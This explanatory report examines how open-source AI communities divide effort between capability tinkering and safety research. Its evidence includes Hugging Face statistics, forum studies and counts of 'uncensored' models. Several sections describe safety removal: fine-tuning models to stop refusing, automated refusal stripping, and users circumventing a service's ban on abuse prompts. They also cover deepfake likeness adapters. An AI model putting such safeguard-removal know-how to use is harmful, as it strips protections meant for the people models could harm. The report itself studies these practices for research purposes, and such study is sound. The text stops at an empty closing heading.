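# How open-source AI communities divide their effort between improving models and safety research

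## What counts as capability tinkering, what counts as safety research, and how can effort be measured?

Open-source AI communities are loose groups of people who publish AI models, datasets and software for others to use, inspect and change. They took this practice from open-source programmers, who share code and build on one another's work. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) traces the practice for large language models to EleutherAI, a research group that formed on the chat service Discord and published a training dataset in December 2020 and a model in March 2021.

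Members of these communities spend some of their time making models more able, cheaper to run or better suited to someone's taste, and some testing models or working out how they function. The balance matters because a common argument for openness depends on enough outsiders spending time on auditing. Its supporters borrow a maxim from open-source software, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and infer that public models will be safer because outsiders can audit them.

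### Who contributes

Hobbyists adapt models to their own computers and interests. Academics publish the models, data and code behind their papers, and independent researchers do similar work without a university post. Company employees also contribute publicly, as part of their jobs or in their spare time.

Writers often use the label "volunteers" loosely for all of these people. The BigScience workshop, which built a multilingual language model called BLOOM, had over 1,000 "volunteers". Osborne and colleagues note that they came from more than 250 institutions, so many of them probably drew a salary that covered some of the work. The same study ranked publishers by their number of models among the 100 most used in Hugging Face's demonstration apps. An individual account called nitrosocke had five, as many as Stability AI, the company where the account's owner worked.

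Researchers also can't easily check who is paid, because the largest model-sharing site gives them no data on users' employers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) uses the category "unaffiliated developers", which leaves open whether anyone pays them. Companies also do work that looks just like a hobbyist's. In the first seven months of 2026, the chip maker AMD uploaded many converted versions of other organisations' very large models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on the open-model market. Many of the models that AMD and its rival Nvidia publish are tuned to their own chips and also serve to advertise them.

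### What they work on

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Open-source AI is a stricter standard that also covers code and information about the training data. Few well-known models meet it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that shipped the "data recipe" the standard asks for. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone do not give people the access they need to study a system. This matters for safety work because someone with only the weights can examine a model's internals but cannot trace a behaviour back to the data that produced it.

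A model hub is a website where people publish and download models and datasets. The largest is Hugging Face. It had more than 18 million users when Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Each entry on a hub is called a repository and may hold a model, a dataset or software. A model usually comes with a model card, a document describing its purpose, training, performance and risks.

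Training a large model from nothing costs far more than most contributors can pay, so they start from one that a company has released and make a derivative model. They have several ways to do it:

- Fine-tuning is further training on chosen data, for example on medical questions or on fiction in a particular style.
- An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) credits such methods with greatly reducing the computing power that fine-tuning needs.
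- Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, often by a kind of averaging, in the hope that the result keeps the strengths of each.
- Quantization stores the parameters at lower precision. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for many home computers.

Two other kinds of work study a model instead of changing it. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that breaks the model's internal activity into features, which people try to match to ideas such as "legal language" or "flattery". Evaluation systematically tests what a model can do or how it behaves. It includes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and overlaps with red teaming, in which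 people try to make a system misbehave to find its faults.

### Four classes of work

Capability tinkering is work that makes a model do more, cost less to run or suit a user's taste. Unsloth, for example, publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other people's models. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks it as the third-largest source for derivatives. Calling work tinkering doesn't mean it has little value, and some of it is work that nobody else was likely to do. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no commercial market.

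Safety research is work meant to understand, test or reduce harmful or unintended behaviour of AI systems. A researcher who trains sparse autoencoders on an open-weight model to find out what makes it deceive users is doing safety research, and so is a group that red-teams a chatbot and publishes the failures. People disagree about what else to include. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists who favour openness. It treats safety as a property of a whole system at least as much as of a model, and it includes content filters, better documentation and tests in more languages. Someone worried mainly about models that deceive or resist their operators would count less work as safety research.

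Safety removal means modifying a model so that it no longer refuses requests its developer trained it to refuse. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that people can sometimes strip the guardrails from open models, which is one reason safety advocates worry about them. A hobbyist might fine-tune a model on thousands of examples in which the assistant always complies, then publish the result as "uncensored". For its users, this is an improvement because the model does more of what they ask. Safety removal should still be counted separately, because including it in capability tinkering would hide work that undoes safety training, and counting every repository that mentions "safety" or "refusal" as safety research could wrongly include it there.

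The remaining class is work that serves more than one purpose, and it is large enough to make any clean division between capability work and safety research difficult. For example, a general test suite runs a model through benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and offensive language. A hobbyist may use it to choose the best of twenty merged models, while a safety researcher uses it to check whether quantization has weakened a model's refusals. The maintainer serves both and may never learn how much of the use is for each purpose. It is also unclear whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. Some of the benefit also goes to people outside the community. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that evaluations and tools from open contributors often end up enriching the large firms that train closed models.

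Studies of model internals raise the same problem. Representation engineering is a method for finding the patterns of internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening them. François and colleagues cite it as interpretability that leads to safety because it brought an 18% improvement on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of whether models avoid common falsehoods. But a model that states fewer falsehoods is also a better product. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines the same problem at the largest AI laboratories, where a regulator might want to reserve computing power for safety. Outsiders can measure how much computing power a project uses, but it is harder for them to judge what kind of research the project is, and genuine safety work sometimes also makes models more capable.

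The definitions above classify work by the contributor's intent, so it can be judged when it is published, before anyone knows its effects. However, contributors often do not record their intent. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.82 million models on Hugging Face in which 96% had at least one important descriptive field missing or wrong, and another of 159,000 models in which only 18% gave any information about bias. A model card that does not mention safety is therefore poor evidence that its author ignored it, and automatic sorting by label will misclassify much of the work.

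### Proxies for effort

Effort means, roughly, the hours that people put in. Nobody logs those hours across a whole community, so researchers count something else.

Repositories are the easiest to count, but each counts as one, whether it took a minute or a year. A contributor can write a short program that quantizes every new model on the day it appears and uploads each version separately, while a year of interpretability research may produce a single repository, or none. Software also now does more of the publishing. Hugging Face's *Agent Usage on the Hugging Face Hub* describes coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) building and uploading datasets and training models on the site. To filter out clutter, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads as meaningful. This helps, but it replaces a measure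 of output with a weak measure of popularity.

Downloads indicate demand rather than effort. A quantized chatbot that took five minutes to make may attract a million downloads, while a careful study of one model's internals may attract forty. Downloads are also a rough measure of demand. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files in a repository, including requests for only a file's details. Every file counts in GGUF, a format popular for running quantized models at home, so a user who copies a whole repository of GGUF files registers several downloads. For datasets, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* says that everything one internet address fetches within five minutes counts once. The download counts of a quantized model and a safety test dataset are therefore in different units. Automated software pipelines inflate the totals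 for small models, according to Hugging Face (2026), and some users download a model repeatedly to raise its score, according to AI World. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, Hugging Face staff member yjernite advises researchers to treat the counts as noisy and to allow for that when they present findings.

Code contributions seem to be a closer measure of labour. The usual unit is the commit, a saved change to a repository, and for ordinary software a long run of commits suggests sustained work. But Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, point out that developers typically release a model as the finished output of a training run and rarely update it, so weeks of preparation can appear as one commit. A project's code may be on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, while its discussion is on Discord or Reddit. Osborne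 and colleagues add that repositories don't record mentoring or hackathons. Coding agents have since made commits a much less reliable measure of human work. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 136.1 million commits and proposed changes on public GitHub to such agents, and one of them saves a commit after every instruction its user types.

Papers are easier to sort because their authors state a purpose. They also take effort to write, so a paper seldom represents only a few minutes' work. But hobbyists rarely write them, so a count of papers will include most academic interpretability research and almost none of the fine-tuning that people do in their evenings. It will therefore tend to make a community look more devoted to safety than it is.

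Hours reported in surveys or diaries are the closest measure of effort, but they depend on memory and on who chooses to answer. A survey sent through a safety group's mailing list is likely to overstate how much safety research the wider community does. Respondents also have to decide for themselves whether work on a general test suite counts as capability work or safety research.

### Repositories against hours

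Two of these measures can diverge widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in one year a community publishes 1,000 automated conversions of existing models, each taking a person 5 minutes, and 10 interpretability projects, each taking 200 hours and producing one repository.

| | Repositories | Hours each | Total hours | Share of repositories | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
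| Automated conversions | 1,000 | 1/12 | about 83 | 99% | 4% |
| Interpretability projects | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 1% | 96% |

Someone who counts repositories will conclude that the community does almost nothing but tinker, while someone who counts hours will conclude that it does almost nothing but safety research. The two kinds of work would take equal hours only if each conversion took two hours instead of five minutes. However, the hour count depends heavily on a few large projects. If one of the ten safety projects turned out to serve capability as much as safety, nearly 10% of the community's hours would be reclassified, compared with 0.1% of its repositories.

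In real communities, some fine-tunes take months and some interpretability demos take an afternoon, so the 4% is not an estimate. But it shows that a lopsided count of repositories cannot establish how people spend their time.

No study found so far measures the split directly. The closest count is a by-product of *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a way to restore safety to models that have lost some of it in fine-tuning. To choose models for its tests, the project collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small open-weight models, kept the 1,298 whose model cards passed a keyword filter, and had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each card. By the model's answers, 1,067 cards documented the intended task, and 147, or about 5% of everything collected, documented any safety-related intent or measures. The figure has all the faults of counting repositories,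 and a single sentence about safety might have been enough for a yes.

Any answer therefore has to combine partial evidence from sources that are likely to be biased in different directions. Repository counts probably overstate tinkering because model conversion is so easy to automate, while paper counts probably overstate safety research. A conclusion supported by both counts is more reliable than one based on either alone.

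## What do contributors to model hubs build?

Much of the identifiable work on Hugging Face consists of new versions of models that companies trained. Contributors fine-tune these models for a task or a style, shrink them to run on home computers, and convert them for use in particular programs. But a large share of the site's models have few users and little documentation, and their purpose is hard to determine.

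### Many models, few users

Osborne and colleagues analysed an early snapshot of the site, with 348,181 models, 65,761 datasets and 156,642 Spaces, which are small web applications for trying models. More than 70% of the models had no downloads, and 1% of them accounted for 99% of downloads. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the public count for each model covers only the past 30 days, so some of the models with no downloads may have been downloaded earlier.

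They also mapped collaboration among roughly 100,000 developers and found that 89% had not worked with anyone else on a model. Earlier research that they cite found an average of 1.18 authors per model, although a few collaborative models, such as BLOOM, had up to 20 maintainers. That research also found that developers' later changes mostly aimed to improve a model's performance, whereas maintainers of ordinary software concentrate on fixing bugs and adding features. This is fairly direct evidence that hub contributors favour capability work, but it covers only changes to models already published there, which excludes work such as red-teaming reports and interpretability papers.

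The hub has since grown more than eightfold, and downloads are about as concentrated as before. According to 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's summer report, the hub held 2.96 million public models at the end of July 2026, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year, and 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of downloads. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* puts those 50 publishers' share of downloads at 80.22%.

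Some published figures on download concentration conflict. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. That figure seems to come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, where it is the share held by the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week over five years. The spring report also says about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads, while the summer report says 85.6% do. This is unlikely to be a real change. The summer figure leaves about 426,000 models with at least 200 downloads, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* had already counted 851,000 such models a year earlier, and a model's lifetime total cannot fall. The reports probably count downloads differently.

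### Family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces how models on Hugging Face descend from one another. People who publish a derivative there can tag it with its parent and its type (fine-tune, adapter, quantization or merge). The researchers used the tags of 1.86 million models to link parents to children. One of the trees begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite had 18 direct children, 13 quantizations and 5 fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own, and the rest of the tree descends from them.

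People seldom build on a quantization or an adapter, probably because these are usually finished products for someone to run. They more often fine-tune an existing fine-tune, and some chains reach nearly 40 generations. Across the site, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, equal to about a tenth of the number of models. They describe merges as "considerably more rare" than other derivatives and give no totals for adapters or quantizations.

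Counts of derivatives are too low because contributors don't always name the parent model. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number rose to over 200,000 when Hugging Face included every model tagged Qwen.

The number of recorded derivatives has kept growing since then. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. It also lists Qwen's total as 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Qwen had passed 170,000 by the autumn report, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news story. Contributors added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year, so they kept adapting these models between major releases as well as just after them.

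At the end of July, the three companies' families together contained about 290,000 recorded derivatives, only a tenth of the models on the site. The rest may include unlabelled derivatives, small models trained from scratch, abandoned experiments and coursework. Their documentation is little help in telling them apart. A third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card. Derivatives usually had one, but it was on average half as long as the parent's. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

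The labels that contributors do fill in mostly describe a model's function. Text generation is the most common task, and the model with the most direct derivatives is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. A base model often supports many languages, while its fine-tunes usually list one or a few, most often English. About 15% of derivatives have a different licence from their parent model's, and the change tends to loosen the terms. Many drop a restriction, such as the ban on sexually explicit uses in the licence for Google's Gemma models. Laufer and colleagues suggest that contributors' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement.

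The most downloaded model in the data is a classifier that detects explicit images, which counts as a safety tool if safety research includes content filters. Its download count probably reflects how often websites screen images automatically, and it doesn't measure how many people build filters.

### Whose models people download

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal download records for every week from June 2020 to August 2025. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, they filtered these records to bring them closer to real use:

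- They counted at most one download per user per day, which removes many repeats by automated software.
- They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads between them, or 97.6% of the total.
- In many comparisons, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Old models would otherwise dominate, because software keeps fetching them for no real purpose. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program that runs language models, download a small model called OPT-125M that few people use.

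These filters suit a study of adoption, but they probably remove much safety research. More than half the models on the site fall below the 200-download threshold, and a set of sparse autoencoders for one model could easily be among them. The one-year limit has a similar effect because interpretability researchers often study small models such as GPT-2 for years after their release.

Paid annotators then recorded the training methods of the 2,875 models that had been weekly favourites. The table gives percentages of downloads. A model can count towards both a publisher and a method.

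| | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher: companies | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Publisher: individual users | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Publisher: community groups | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Publisher: universities | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Publisher: non-profits | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Method: quantization | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| Method: adapters and similar | 0.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
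| Method: merging | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Most of the decline in companies' share had happened by 2023, when people were already making styles for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Individual users gained most of what companies lost, but their share has been roughly level since 2024. More recently, growth has come from community groups and from quantized models, whose share more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. Universities, which do much of the published safety research, have stayed at about 9% throughout.

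Hugging Face's spring report describes the companies' decline as a fall in their share of "overall development". The download data can't establish that, because downloads measure use, not development. When a hobbyist converts a company's model, each download of the converted version normally counts for the hobbyist. In some of their charts, Longpre and colleagues credit these downloads to the company instead. The choice depends on whether a researcher wants to know whose files people use or whose training they rely on.

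None of the training methods in the study is specific to safety. The closest is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Models trained with it made up 4.1% of downloads in 2025, compared with 0.1% up to 2022. But developers use the method both to make models more helpful and to teach them to refuse harmful requests, so this growth could reflect either aim.

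### The repackagers

Many quantized models come from a small number of publishers who repackage other people's work. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025, counting only models from that year. Each converts models that companies release into the format that particular software reads, and often quantizes them as well. LM Studio runs language models on a home computer, ComfyUI generates images and video, and MLX is Apple's software for running and training models on its own chips.

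This service has become more useful as models have grown. The average downloaded model had 827 million parameters in 2023 and 20.8 billion in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. A model with 20.8 billion parameters takes up about 42 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is too much for almost any home graphics card, but only about 10 gigabytes at 4 bits. But the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million parameters, so most of the increase in the average comes from a minority of users with very large models.

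The chip makers Nvidia and AMD each released more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, far more than other American organisations. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters in that period were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise adapted from Chinese ones. Nvidia and AMD also publish many adapted models, although they can afford far more computing power than any hobbyist, so a lack of money can't be the only reason people adapt models instead of training new ones.

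Repackaging counts as capability tinkering because it makes models cheaper to run, but it also helps safety researchers. A university group can study a quantized model when the original would not fit on its hardware. Repackagers also influence which versions of a model most hobbyists run. If they tested each conversion for weakened refusals before publishing it, a small amount of safety work would reach many users. Download data can't show whether any of them do this.

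### Agents as contributors

Coding agents now do some of the work on the hub, and Hugging Face has published data on their activity since April 2026. The company's Python library labels each request an agent makes, and Hugging Face has recorded tens of millions of these requests so far. In June, Anthropic's Claude Code made 24% of the requests and OpenAI's Codex made 20%, while 38% came from agents that had not registered a name.

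In May, the command-line version of the coding agent Cursor accounted for 15% of the requests but only 7% of the users, which suggests that a fairly small group was running heavy automated jobs.

The data don't measure how many repositories agents create, because requests include searches and downloads as well as uploads. Hugging Face publishes only each agent's share of agent traffic, so outsiders can't work out how much of the site's total activity comes from agents. Requests are labeled as agent traffic only if they come through the Python library and the agent identifies itself, so the count probably misses many.

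Even so, a new repository is weaker evidence of human effort than it was when Osborne and colleagues collected their data. 凤凰网 reports that the site gained about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026, or more than 6,500 a day. If one person with an agent can train and publish twenty variants of a model overnight, the number of repositories will rise much faster than the hours people work.

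AI agents probably add more to the count of tinkering repositories than to other counts, because model conversion and routine fine-tuning are easy to automate. But an agent can also run a safety benchmark on hundreds of models and upload each set of results separately, so counts of safety repositories will need the same caution.

### How to count safety repositories

Neither Laufer and colleagues nor Longpre and colleagues report how many repositories concern interpretability, safety or red teaming. They sort models by features such as publisher, task, licence and training method, and a safety project and a capability project can share all of these.

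Dataset downloads give only an ambiguous hint of contributors' interest in safety. In a 2025 overview of the hub, Hugging Face reported that the most downloaded datasets of all time are evaluation benchmarks, and took this as a sign that the community prioritizes rigorous testing. But every team that wants to compare its new model with others needs the same benchmarks, whether or not it is interested in safety.

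The material for a proper count is public. Hugging Face's overview lists one dataset with statistics on the whole hub, called hub-stats, as well as weekly snapshots and a collection of model cards. A researcher could use them in this way:

1. Choose a date and search the tags and names of all models for terms such as "interpretability", "sparse autoencoder" and "red teaming". Search separately for terms such as "uncensored", which point to safety removal.
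2. Search the model cards for the same terms, because many contributors don't add tags.
3. Read a random sample of the matches to find out how many are genuine. A model that checks whether builders are wearing safety helmets would match "safety" but has nothing to do with the safety of AI.
4. Read a random sample of the models that did not match, to estimate how many safety projects the search missed.
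5. Group the results by project. One interpretability project may publish a separate repository for each layer of a model.
6. Do the same for datasets, since people who red-team a model often publish the prompts they used and no model at all.

Checking for missed projects could change the answer completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search finds 6,000 matches among 3 million models and that half of them are genuine. The researcher then reads the model cards of 1,000 models that did not match and finds 2 safety projects. That rate implies about 6,000 missed projects across the hub, twice the 3,000 that the search found. But an estimate from two cases is very uncertain, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 700 to 22,000. To narrow the range, the researcher would have to read many thousands of model cards, or have a language model classify them and then check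 the results.

A count of this kind would not measure hours of work. It would be more useful for tracking change, using the weekly snapshots. If safety repositories grew by 10% in a year when the whole hub grew by 30%, their share of the hub would fall by about 15%. The researcher would then need to find out whether people had lost interest in safety or agents had uploaded more conversions.

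## What do fine-tuning communities want from their models?

Model hub labels seldom show why someone made a model, but hobbyists discuss their reasons at length on forums. Many want a model that runs on their own computer and does one thing well, such as writing fiction, helping with code or handling a language that large companies neglect. Some want a model that never refuses a request, and researchers in three studies have tried to count such models.

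### Home hardware and particular tasks

r/LocalLLaMA, a section of the discussion site Reddit, is a large forum for people who run language models on their own machines. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 of its posts from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to sort them by topic. Translation had 367 posts, story writing 363 and code assistants 311. Another 476 concerned quantization, 177 concerned running models on phones and 117 concerned medical models. No single hobby seems to dominate, but the software left 23,123 posts unsorted, so the real balance could be different.

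The researchers also read 134 posts and 2,270 comments closely to learn why people choose open-weight models. Of the passages they labelled, 219 concerned tools that members had built, such as a program that reorders a news feed to suit its owner. Another 89 concerned sensitive data, 42 role-play and 34 censorship. One member used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' conversations private. Others complained that companies change their hosted models without notice, which breaks software that depends on them.

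Cost is a less clear-cut reason to run models at home. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another worked out that an Apple laptop would have to run non-stop for six years to pay for itself. The $20 figure leaves out the price of the hardware, so running models at home probably saves money mainly for people who already own a powerful computer.

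Hobbyists have a clearer reason to fine-tune models for small languages. A Finnish speaker on the forum complained that the only open-weight model that handled Finnish well had over 300 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Other members shared a Dutch fine-tune, medical models for 50 languages and a dataset of Japanese web novels with English translations.

Comments on Hugging Face are more about getting a model to work at all. *When Models Meet Users* sorted 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models. Of these, 85 concerned permission to download a model, mostly one of Meta's, and about 60 concerned installing one. Fine-tuning came up in 49 threads, memory use in 27 and quantization in 16. The 38 models all had busy discussion pages, so the sample mostly misses the niche fine-tunes that hobbyists make for each other.

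### Image styles and likenesses

Many people who fine-tune image generators share their work on the website Civitai. By late 2024 it held more than 225,000 adapters and similar small modifications, according to *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024). Nearly all were LoRAs, a type of adapter that can teach a model a style or subject from as few as 10 to 20 pictures.

Many of those subjects are real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 models on the site tagged "celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total. About 27,500 were LoRAs, or roughly an eighth of the site's LoRAs if the two counts are comparable. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women.

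Some people use fine-tuned models to make sexual images of others without their consent. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) followed links from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and found 1,451 models that their publishers described as "not safe for work". Of these, 864 were adapters that each reproduced one person's likeness, almost always a female celebrity's. Civitai, a model-sharing site, removed its models of real people in May 2025. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in sharing on 4chan two months later, so some of the activity may have moved there. Each of the ten most influential users there had contributed at least one post involving content that targeted a minor.

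Adapters that add a person's likeness to a model don't remove its refusals, so they count as capability tinkering. Some of the best-documented harm from hobbyist fine-tuning comes from these adapters rather than from removing safeguards.

### What people make and what they use

A model's tags can be a poor guide to how people use it. Only 46 of the 34,000 celebrity models on Civitai had a tag for sexual content. But 73% of the images users posted to the site in April 2024 were rated "not safe for work", up from 56% six months earlier, according to a study by Palmini and colleagues cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

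For language models, good usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of different models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled there in 2025, and programming 15–20%. OpenRouter sorts only about 0.25% of prompts by subject, and its role-play category includes adult content and other creative dialogue. Programming requests tend to be much longer than others, often with over 20,000 tokens of input, so role-play's lead would probably be even larger if measured by number of requests.

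*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that programming accounts for half of the classified tokens across all models on OpenRouter, including closed ones, and technology for another fifth. Role-play is much more prominent among open-weight models. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that this is because content filters restrict these models less.

Few people on OpenRouter seem to use hobbyists' uncensored models for role-play. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found only one such model among the 529 on the service in October 2025. The open-weight models that handled the most tokens came from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Apparently, companies' unmodified models can meet much of the demand for role-play. But OpenRouter doesn't record what people do on their own computers, where hobbyists run most of their fine-tunes.

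### How common is safety removal?

The most recent count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and added everything from 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates, which a language model then sorted. It rejected 30% as false matches and left 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026:

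- 3,471 original models
- 8,164 repackaged copies of those models
- 547 merges
- 178 datasets

Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

At least 1,055 accounts made the original safety-removed models, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. Only 24% of the accounts that made originals also repackaged models. Most safety removal is therefore done by many people who each do a little, while a few large conversion services make most of the copies. The monthly number of originals rose sharply in late 2025, after a developer automated safety removal.

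Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to September 2025. The search terms included "uncensored" and "unsafe" but also "roleplay", so the total may include ordinary fiction models whose refusals haven't been removed. Copies count the same as originals in this total.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest total for 2025, with 11,598 uncensored models up to July. The researchers trained a classifier on models they had already labelled as censored or uncensored, then used it to label others from their descriptions and from the models and datasets behind them. Their definition of uncensored covers any model without proper safeguards, including base models whose developers never added any. The most downloaded model on their list is one of these base models, an early release from the French company Mistral.

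The table compares each total with the approximate size of the hub at the time.

| Study | Data up to | Repositories | Models on the hub | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 1.9 million | 0.6% |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | 2 million | 0.4% |
| 10a Labs, everything | March 2026 | 12,360 | 2.6 million | 0.5% |
| 10a Labs, originals only | March 2026 | 3,471 | 2.6 million | 0.1% |

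Lin and colleagues compare their total with the 700,000 models on the hub in June 2024, which would make the share 1.7%, but they finished collecting data a year later. The 1.9 million in the table is from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which counted the hub's models in August 2025. The 2.6 million is an estimate that assumes steady growth between Hugging Face's totals for January and July 2026.

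In the first two rows, the later count of uncensored models is a quarter lower than the one from two months earlier, almost certainly because the studies used different definitions and search terms. The studies agree better on proportions. About 28% of the repositories that 10a Labs found are originals, and about 25% of the models that Lin and colleagues found are not compressed copies.

The share of the whole hub also understates how common safety removal is among people who adapt chat models, because the hub holds many other kinds of model. The Alibaba, Google and Meta families had about 290,000 recorded derivatives in July 2026, and 12,360 is about 4% of that. The 4% is only a rough estimate because the two counts cover different models and dates.

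Download counts suggest a modest audience. The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj studied had 43.1 million downloads in total, while a single popular model from Alibaba had 38.4 million. Quantized versions made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, so many of the copies that inflate the repository count have few users.

Most of these models probably work as labeled. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80% of the requests on average. Five unmodified models complied with 19%.

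### Why people remove refusals

Some hobbyists object to refusals in principle. Lee and colleagues report that members of r/LocalLLaMA called companies' safety filters "paternalistic" and compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". The developer of a program that removes refusals gives political reasons in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a news report by the American broadcaster NPR. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that powerful people will entrench their position if they alone have unrestricted models.

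Fiction is a more practical reason. Horror writers need villains who do terrible things, and many people want erotic role-play. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of the 11,598 models they studied for stated purposes and found sexual role-play in 3,446, sexual storytelling in 2,369, unrestricted coding in 807 and offensive cybersecurity in 413. One model can have several purposes. Copies usually repeat the original's description, so the figures partly reflect which models people repackaged most. Some forum members defended erotic role-play as a safer alternative to pornography, while a few worried that it could distort how users see other people.

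Security work can also require answers that ordinary models refuse to give, because testers have to understand an attack to defend against it. The head of an AI security company told NPR that models that don't refuse requests can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. A counterterrorism researcher said police might use such a model to simulate possible attacks.

Privacy explains why people run models at home better than it explains why they remove safeguards, since an unmodified model run at home is just as private. Curiosity is a plausible motive but hard to measure. The 61% of makers who published only one model may have been trying out a technique, or they may have stopped because they had the model they wanted. Removing safeguards can also earn money. 10a Labs reports that a commercial AI service commissioned an uncensored model from a hobbyist developer and sells access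 to it.

### Documented harms

Showing that these models are available is much easier than showing what people do with them, because developers can't see how a model is used on someone's home computer. Much of the evidence is anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls was recommended a program that removes refusals. Researchers who tested some of the models worry that they encourage violent plans as well as answering questions about them.

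Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Some advertised applications, and in others experienced users taught newcomers to build their own. The researchers also identified 52 web services that run on such models. One erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users had hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service banned these prompts and had begun to delete them, but some users got around the ban.

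Public software provides broader but less direct evidence of what these communities want. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues examined 229 applications and judged most benign. They classified 14 (6%) as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. The two percentages measure different things, and neither shows how often anyone used the software to cause harm.

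It is also unclear how much harm refusals would have prevented. WYSU reports that people have used popular chatbots, with their safeguards in place, to plan mass violence and to make sexual images of children.

### Safety work in the same communities

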